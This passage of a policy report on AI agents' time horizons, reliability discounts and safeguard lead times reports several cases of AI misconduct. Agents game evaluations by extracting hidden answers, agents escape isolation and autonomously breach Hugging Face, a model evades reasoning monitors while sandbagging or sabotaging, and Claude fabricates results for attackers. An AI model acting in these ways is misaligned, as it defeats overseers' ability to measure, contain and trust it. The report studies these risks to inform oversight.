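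For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which only one sample in 40 exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed most other methods of calculation would give values below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its final limit.

The 60-day allowance raises such a projection by about 20% if horizons double every seven months, and by about 40% if they double every four. Much of the remaining margin probably came from uncertainty about the starting point. The projected 13 hours 25 minutes was five times the measured horizon, but only 2.3 times the upper end of the measurement's confidence interval.

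METR then applied a discount for unreliability. It expected agents' 80% horizon to be about a quarter of their 50% horizon unless they became much more robust. Even an agent at the 20-hour limit would therefore have an 80% horizon of about five hours, and would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for an unfamiliar board game.

The discount for messiness was based on experience with earlier agents, which did better on software tests than in real settings. METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI even on short tasks, although agents at the time had time horizons of about an hour. METR did not quantify this gap between tests and real use.

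To rule out a tenfold speed-up of research, METR relied on the time people spend checking agents' work. It estimated that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. If checking takes a tenth of the original time, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold, even if the agent writes the code instantly. For rogue replication, METR relied on the high reliability an agent in hiding would need.

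METR concluded that both dangers were unlikely, and that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents was very low for the next six months. It assumed that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would disrupt the trend. METR also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

### Did the number hold?

The table shows the leading models that METR measured over the following seven months. Any run in which the model cheated counts as a failure.

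| Model | Developer | Measurement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 5.7 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3 hours |

Two of these figures are second-hand. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the GPT-5.4 figure comes from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which its publisher labels as AI-generated.

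METR's limit of 13 hours 25 minutes applied only to OpenAI's models, and none of them exceeded it on this scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours. It came out after the six months had ended, but under METR's 60-day allowance, OpenAI would have had an equally capable model internally on about 27 April, within the period.

The time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR treats cheating. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts such runs as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

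In November 2025 the same choice had made little difference, changing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when assessing whether an agent can do the intended work, but less sense when assessing whether it could break into something, because finding an unintended way to the answer takes some of the same skill.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 13 hours 25 minutes about four months after METR's assessment. That figure was a limit on OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's model didn't break it, but anyone who read it as a limit on AI in general would have been misled. A limit at the 97.5th percentile has a 2.5% chance of being too low for one developer. If five developers each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would exceed the limit would be about 12%.

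METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, so the projection and the later measurements use different scales. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. If the change had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 11% to 55%, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the same projection would have given a limit of 15 to 21 hours. Mythos Preview's measured horizon of "at least 16 hours" could be above or below that limit. By February, METR (2026) already called the new set nearly saturated in its monthly progress report, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It is therefore unclear whether Mythos Preview exceeded the 20-hour limit.

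METR's discount for unreliability was about right. Applying it to 13 to 20 hours meant dividing by four, which gives roughly three to five hours, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. Models also remained unreliable on long tasks. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, Cotra reports that of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

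### Did the risk conclusions hold?

METR's conclusion about a tenfold speed-up of AI research held for the full six months and still holds. In June 2026, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. In November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports an objection from Ord, who thinks an unusually large training run gave Mythos a one-off jump and that the figure is about 1.4 without it. These estimates measure a whole company's progress rather than the speed of its researchers, but they are all far below ten.

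Some of METR's reasons went out of date sooner than its conclusion. METR had treated test results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. In March 2026, Cotra judged that agents' horizon on very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser, already exceeded 100 hours, when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours. By that estimate, METR's assumption had failed for this kind of work within four months.

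The early-2025 productivity trial is also a weaker guide than it was. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The two models came out only a few months apart, so evidence about AI-assisted work can go out of date quickly. Because both groups had AI help, the pilot doesn't measure how close people are to a tenfold gain over working alone.

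Anthropic made a similar but less successful argument in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. This criticism leaves open whether the conclusion was true.

In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one. It put the speed-up at less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. In a November filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expected from its next models. The August judgement had lasted about three months. It was about speed, not reliability, but it shows that a judgement of "not yet" can quickly go out of date when the measurement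 is within 2% of the threshold.

METR's conclusion about rogue replication also appears to have held for the six months it covered. The reasoning behind it looked weaker in July 2026, when agents attacked a real company.

### Hacking

Anthropic published an explicit reliability discount for hacking in November 2025, after discovering that a state-sponsored group was using Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic wrote that such fabrication remained an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks, but did not say when it expected this to change.

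Eight months later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without a person directing them. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

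An attack by so many agents can succeed even if no single agent is dependable. If each of 700 agents had a 1% chance of getting in, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 99.9%. These agents shared what they found, so their attempts were not independent, but sharing also lets one agent's discovery make up for the others' failures. Individual agents may still fabricate results as often as Claude did in 2025, but fabrication was no longer enough to prevent an autonomous attack.

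In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks earlier, METR had taken OpenAI's discovery of the model's cheating and concealment as a good sign that the company could catch more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Noticing a model's bad tendencies is easier than noticing an intrusion in time to stop it, so an assessor shouldn't treat evidence that a company can do the first as evidence that it can do the second.

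AISI has the clearest before-and-after measurements, from its simulated network attack. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack three times in ten attempts, and in May it reported six completions for a newer checkpoint. AISI did not present the 16-step average as a reason for reassurance, but an assessor who had read it as "agents only get halfway" would have been out of date in about two months.

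The average number of steps an agent completes makes it look further from success than it is. Suppose an agent attempts a 32-step attack, has the same chance of success at every step, and stops at its first failure. If that chance is about 95.3%, it will complete 16 steps on average and finish the whole attack 22% of the time. Raising the chance by about three percentage points, to 98.4%, would nearly triple the completion rate, to 60%. Opus 4.6 finished less than 22% of the time, probably because a few steps were much harder than the rest. If so, learning to get past one or two of them can raise the completion rate even more abruptly.

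OpenAI's own ratings moved almost as quickly. Its safety policy has two levels of dangerous hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025. On 5 February 2026, 11 weeks later, it released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High safeguards for hacking. On 1 September, just under seven months after that, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical.

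These dates show how long OpenAI remained confident that a model was below each level, but they are only indirect evidence about reliability discounts. A rating covers everything that limits a model, so a model may fall below High because it is inconsistent, because it lacks some skill, or both. OpenAI described the February step as a precaution, and in August it said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Neither reason was a finding that its models had become more consistent.

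### Discounts that have survived

The discount on agents' research ability has held up best. In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al.) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

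Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. But newer models also did badly on METR's open-ended tasks in November. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The discount on research judgement therefore still held when newer models were tested, which makes it more trustworthy than a discount that nobody has rechecked.

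OpenAI's internal figures are more mixed. In October 2026 its agents still failed more often than they succeeded, both on research tasks of two to four hours and on those of four to eight. OpenAI concludes that people remain a core part of its research. An assessor who said in March that agents usually fail at half-day research tasks would still have been right in October.

But that discount was shrinking. Success on the shorter tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month from March to October, and if it kept rising at that pace, it would pass 50% in early December 2026. Success on the longer tasks would pass 50% in about March 2027. The statement that agents "usually fail" would then have held for nine months for the shorter tasks and a year for the longer ones.

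The discount looks much safer to rely on at stricter success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts agents' 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. An assessor who requires 80% success from an agent working alone on a half-day research task can still cite a large gap between those horizons and the length of the task.

The discount for biology has held mainly because nobody has repeated the trial behind it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. They attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to misuse, some using AI models and the internet and the others using only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

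Only nine people in the trial succeeded, so it could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The trial also tested chatbots that advise a person rather than agents that work alone, and its models are now more than a year old. The result was reasonable evidence at the time that laboratory work was a real obstacle for novices even with AI help, but it can't show that the obstacle is as large today. No comparable trial has used models from 2026, so the result's age is not evidence that it still holds.

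### The forecasting record

Any estimate of how long a discount will last is a forecast, so the record of past forecasts is another check. AI progress on tests has usually come sooner than forecasters expected. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case the faster recent pace continued. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she withdrew the forecast as much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

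By late November, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means roughly 40 hours, it was above her original forecast but still below her revised one, with a month of the year left. She had revised the forecast largely because of a single model, whose time horizon METR could measure only very roughly.

Experts also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially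 underestimating progress on benchmarks.

For real work, forecasts erred in the other direction. The *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100, although in the scenario AI research does not double in speed until early 2027, a few months after METR's finding. An assessor should therefore be quicker to doubt a discount that depends on slow progress in tests than one that depends on the field gap, which has so far closed more slowly than forecasters expected.

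The table lists the discounts in this section and similar threshold judgements. Each duration runs from the date of the claim to the first clear evidence against it, though the claim may have become false earlier.

| Claim | Date | Was unreliability a reason? | What overtook it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR: OpenAI's 50% horizon will stay below 13 h 25 min until April 2026 | November 2025 | No, the discount came afterwards | Nothing from OpenAI, if cheating counts as failure; Claude Mythos Preview passed the figure | Full period for OpenAI; about 4 months for the industry |
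| METR: OpenAI's agents are unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold within six months | November 2025 | Yes | Nothing | Full period, and still holds |
| METR: OpenAI's agents are unlikely to manage rogue replication within six months | November 2025 | Yes | Nothing known, though the Hugging Face attack weakened the reasoning | Full period |
| Anthropic: fabricated results are an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks | November 2025 | Yes | The Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | 8 months at most |
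| OpenAI: hacking ability is below High | November 2025 | Unclear | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI: hacking ability is High but not Critical | February 2026 | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 7 months |
| Possible reading of AISI's results: agents only get halfway through a 32-step attack | February 2026 | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Anthropic: AI has not yet doubled the pace of its progress | August 2026 | No | Anthropic's own filing, November 2026 | About 3 months |
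| Kirgis and colleagues: agents' research does not satisfy experts | July 2026 | In part | Nothing; METR's November tests point the same way | Still holds after 4 months |
| Biology trial: AI gives novices no clear advantage in the laboratory | Summer 2025 | No, it measured help to people | Nothing; nobody has repeated it with 2026 models | Unknown |

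## How much time do safeguards and fresh assessments need?

A developer can stop risky work within a day and restrict access to a model within weeks. Misuse filters and retraining take weeks to months, protecting a model from well-equipped thieves probably takes at least a year, and legislation takes years. A fresh outside assessment takes two weeks to three months. Reliability discounts on agents' hacking ability have mostly lasted two to eight months, which is long enough to put only the quicker safeguards in place.

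| Safeguard | Dated case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping risky work | OpenAI shuts down a training service, 20 July 2026 | Same day |
| Access limits and monitoring | OpenAI's Astra model, from first warning to restricted release, 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| New classifier for training environments | Anthropic, August 2026 | Several weeks, with some environments still on hold |
| Rebuilding the training environments | Anthropic, from April 2026 | About a month |
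| Company-wide security work | Anthropic, early April to early summer 2026 | Two to three months |
| Protecting weights from capable attackers | Anthropic and OpenAI, still in progress after the July 2026 incidents | Probably a year or more |
| Patching outside software | A flaw in the Brotli compression tool, February to autumn 2026 | Seven or eight months |
| Legislation | Illinois's audit duty, signed in July 2026 and starting in 2028 | At least 17 months after signature |

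The figure for protecting weights is an estimate, since neither company has given a completion date. The other rows are based on dated events, but they aren't all measured from the same point. Illinois's 17 months exclude the time legislators spent writing the law, and OpenAI's 27 days began when most of the safeguards already existed in some form.

### From a warning to a restricted release

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, describes two ways a model can reach that level. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet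 its stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Based on further tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September. It said that a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking features first, followed by wider access for defenders. It released the model two days later.

Those 27 days are a poor guide to how long another developer would need. Counting from February, when it put its first safeguards for High hacking ability in place, OpenAI took seven months to build the safeguards on Astra. It strengthened them with each release, and with GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity for signs of an attack.

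Retraining gave the largest measured improvement. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released about ten weeks earlier. But an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight attempts would give the attacker slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and account checks, so the real odds depend on whether those detect someone who keeps trying.

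A developer can also shorten the lead time by accepting more false alarms. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar choice to temporarily widen the safety margin against attempts to get around the safeguards while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Users have to put up with the stricter safeguards until more accurate ones are ready, and a company that is losing customers may be tempted to loosen them early.

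### Emergency measures and finished safeguards

Developers can impose an emergency measure in hours, but it reduces a danger by stopping or restricting the work that causes it, so it lasts only as long as they are willing to accept the disruption. A finished safeguard allows the work to continue, and the lead time that matters for planning is the time it takes to finish one.

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face shows how much the time needed for safeguards and for fresh assessments can differ. Help Net Security reports that the company shut down the container service it used for training on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. A container is a package that keeps a program separate from the rest of a computer. OpenAI also stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that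 could reach the internet.

Restoring the work took much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff fairly quickly set up a more limited way of running code, then examined each job individually. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August, 39 days after the discovery.

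The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first detects a problem, even if everyone met the targets. Anthropic's newer classifier for testing environments avoids this delay by blocking a suspicious command before it runs.

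Despite OpenAI's August work, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that during the pause the company had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to break out, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October. It said its agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could use without its monitors detecting them.

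According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October. If a safeguard's lead time runs until the day it works, nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the lead time was for these repairs.

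Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two programmes that began in April. In one, the company froze changes to the environments it uses to train models by reinforcement learning for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Staff rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that models could cheat on and tasks that were broken. Even then, some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated warnings.

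The other programme was a company-wide security effort. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, suspended most new product features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer. But Anthropic overlooked the tests that outside organisations ran on its models, and Claude models then broke into real computer systems during those tests. In its later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

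After these incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier.

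Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the right length for a pause can't be set in advance and that developers need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The 2026 pauses mostly followed this pattern, and their varied lengths support her point that the time needed depends on the work. A weakness of these pauses is that each company chose its own standard and decided when it had met it. OpenAI's September escape suggests that the August standard was too low, at least for configuration errors.

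Finished safeguards can also go out of date. One of OpenAI's main protections is monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall, so the immediate risk may be lower. But a monitor that takes months to build may need replacing one or two models later.

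### Slower defences

Hosted safeguards are useless against someone who steals the model's weights. Basic improvements to weight security can be quick. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, and Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Stopping a government's hackers is harder, because they can also bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before it arrives. A company can't replace its hardware and vet its suppliers in a few weeks, so it seems reasonable to plan for a year or more.

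Anthropic began its April programme after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A company in that position can't treat the lead time as fixed, since stronger attackers keep raising the standard it has to reach. AI may speed up some of the work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and its agents found and helped close several escape routes during the 11-day September pause. But AI speeds up the search for software flaws much more than it speeds up new hardware or staff checks.

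Outside defences depend on people the developer doesn't control. During the September tests, OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into widely used web software. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release the fix until seven or eight months later, after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Everyone running affected software still had to install the new version, which can take longest on old or critical systems.

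This case is unusual because nobody knew that the fix was urgent. Maintainers who know about an attack can publish an emergency patch much faster. Still, the case shows why the time taken to write a fix is a poor measure of how long patching takes. An agent that can compare old and new source code might spot a quiet fix like this one and attack everyone who has not yet received it.

Legislation is slower still. The law Illinois enacted in July 2026 requires AI developers to undergo audits, but only from 2028. If agents' horizons doubled every 110 days, they would grow about 26-fold in 17 months. Any reliability discount that an assessor could defend today would probably be out of date before the duties in a law drafted today began.

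### How long a fresh assessment takes

METR says a horizon measurement normally takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs should in theory finish in about a day. The rest of the time is spent setting up the model, restarting runs after the equipment breaks, and checking suspicious results by hand.

Publication can take longer. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release, but took 11 weeks to add Gemini 3 Pro. Finishing an assessment in one to two weeks also requires suitable tests, and about ten months have passed between versions of METR's task set. Even with suitable tests, METR may not get a robust figure if the agent cheats, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

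Assessments before a release have to fit the developer's schedule. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policy. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

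A deeper study of the same questions took about six times as long. Infobae reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November, 85 days after it started. Anthropic supplied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff.

Results from the two kinds of assessment can be compatible even when they look contradictory. Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. Six weeks later METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but it attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the index that had sped up by a factor of 1.9, AI therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which is still below two.

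The estimate also rose as newer models entered the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts it at 1.5 or more at the time of the Opus 5.5 card. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. Access to unreleased models mattered more than the number of weeks, because a second ten-day test of the public model would have missed the evidence from them.

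Reviewing a developer's own argument also takes time. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it examined. Anthropic had already sent a revised version on 3 March, which needed a second review. METR's review of Anthropic's wider February risk report, whose argument covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, came out on 8 May. On the same day, METR added the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The review was still a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but by then it did not cover the company's best model.

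These delays use up part of the time a discount lasts. At 110 days per doubling, a fivefold discount lasts 255 days. A two-week measurement takes up about 5% of that time, and an 85-day investigation takes up a third. If the discount was only 2.4-fold, the 85-day investigation takes up more than 60% of the time it lasts. An investigator can reduce the loss by including newer models as they appear, as METR did at Anthropic, so that the findings are current when the work ends.

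Even the most active assessors can't repeat deep studies continuously. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its two risk-assessment exercises of 2026, one in February and March and the other from August to October. The gap of about four months between them is longer than one doubling at the recent pace.

### The limit set by open-weight models

Refusals, classifiers and account bans protect the public only while no comparable model is available for download. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks.

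If horizons double every 110 days, an open-weight agent that lags the best closed agent by four months has a horizon a little under half as long, and one that lags by seven months has a horizon about a quarter as long. Both gaps are smaller than a typical reliability discount, so an assessor who applies a fivefold discount to a closed model can't assume that the best open one is negligible by comparison.

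OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the estimates hold, an open-weight model will match its hacking ability between early January and early April 2027. By the same estimates, open-weight models should have caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High, between June and September 2026.

These dates could be too early, because a lag measured on tests is weak evidence of the lag in messy conditions, and a developer may match a leading model's test performance without matching its reliability. The dates could also be too late for attackers, who can remove an open model's refusals, while the public version of a closed model still has its safeguards. The lag also doesn't apply to each release separately, so one unusually strong open model could suddenly close it.

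Defences that don't depend on the developer need to be ready before the lag ends. OpenAI's decision to give defenders early access to Astra therefore makes sense, because they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and the company began reporting them to the maintainers. But if a repair takes as long as Brotli's to reach users, the lag will end before those users are protected. A developer doesn't necessarily gain time by delaying its release, because its competitors keep working during the delay.

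### When frameworks and laws require a new assessment

The main rules come from three company policies, a European code and a Californian law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out how each company will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks.

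| Document | When it requires reassessment | Does it look ahead? | Reliability trend required? | Expiry date for a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | Risk report every three to six months | Partly, through a roadmap for future safeguards | No | No, but a new report replaces the old one |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Before releasing a new leading model, or after a major change in a model's capability or use | Partly, since Critical models need safeguards during development | No | No |
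| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | At regular intervals, and after an exceptional jump in capability | Yes, through alert levels set below the threshold | No | No |
| EU code (July 2025) | Before release, then generally at least every six months for a developer's most capable models | Yes, through estimates of when models will reach the next level of risk | No | No date, but the developer must describe what would invalidate its finding |
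| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | With each new or substantially changed model; normally every three months for risks from internal use | No forecast required | No | No |

If agents' horizons double every 110 days, they grow by a factor of 1.8 over a fixed interval of three months and 3.2 over one of six months. A finding that relies on a fivefold discount will usually still hold after six months, if none of the discount had been used up at the start. One that relies on a 2.4-fold discount will go out of date after about four and a half months, some six weeks before the next report.

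Rules tied to new models avoid part of this problem, because large improvements usually come with a new release. They work less well when an existing model becomes more capable through a better scaffold or a larger computing budget. OpenAI's framework and SB 53 both cover substantial changes, but the developer has to notice when outsiders find a better way to use its model.

Google DeepMind's alert levels come closest to the calculation in this report. The company sets them so that a model triggers an alert if it might reach the real threshold before the next round of tests. It can also test more often if progress is so fast that the margin between the alert level and the threshold is too small. This approach accounts for how fast models improve, but not separately for how fast agents become more reliable.

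The EU code comes closest to setting an expiry date for a risk assessment. It requires a developer that judges a model's risks acceptable to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. If the judgement relied on the model being unreliable, the developer could name a success rate, such as 80% on a particular simulated attack, and would then have to reassess once an agent reached it. The code does not require developers to be that specific.

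Risk thresholds often don't specify how reliable a model must be to meet them. OpenAI's definition of Critical, for example, describes what a model "can" do but not how often it must succeed. Two assessors could therefore agree that an agent completes an attack once in 20 attempts and still disagree about its rating. OpenAI has tended towards caution, treating Astra as possibly Critical before the company had finished testing, but its definition did not require this.

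Developers sometimes recheck a discount without a rule that tells them to. Anthropic had judged that its earlier model Mythos 5.1 could not help substantially with novel biological or chemical weapons, partly because of specific weaknesses it had found in tests. When it assessed Opus 5.5, it rechecked those weaknesses and found no improvement on several of them. A general remark that the earlier model was "unreliable" would not have given Anthropic anything specific to retest. For misalignment, Anthropic carried over the August risk report's overall conclusion that catastrophic harm is unlikely into the Opus 5.5 system card, but did not say how many more models that conclusion should cover.

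## When should safeguard work begin?

Work on a safeguard should begin when the time left until agents cross the capability threshold equals the safeguard's lead time plus a margin for error. If C is the projected crossing date, L the lead time and M the margin, then

start date = C − L − M

A developer can restate this as a horizon, which is easier to compare with new test results than a date is. Suppose the threat requires tasks of length T, and the best horizon at the success rate the attack needs doubles every d months. Work then begins when that horizon reaches

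T / 2^((L + M)/d)

The exponent counts the doublings that will take place during the lead time and the margin.

Suppose agents become dangerous once they can complete 40-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the safeguard takes 12 months to build. If the 80% horizon doubles every seven months, close to the long-run pace of 196 days in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it grows 3.3-fold during the build, so work has to start when the horizon reaches about 12 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold, and work has to start at 5 hours. At the faster pace, a four-month safety margin allows for one more doubling and lowers the starting point to 2.5 hours.

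An agent at that trigger would still fail at 40-hour tasks about 73% of the time, based on METR's curve with a fivefold reliability gap. A reliability discount can therefore be correct on the day safeguard work has to start.

The rule is a more exact version of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a certain capability, specific safeguards must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how a developer can turn such a promise into a roadmap by forecasting when its models will reach the capability and hiring enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. It also recommends a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near. Developers can use the formula above to calculate the size of that buffer.

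Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar buffer in its alert levels. If a model triggers an alert but turns out to be far from the threshold, Google may move the alert level. But the company may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold, because it can't always anticipate which ones a future model will need. That could work for a safeguard that takes a few weeks, but if one takes a year, the company would be unprotected for most of that year unless it stopped using the model.

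### A separate trigger for each safeguard

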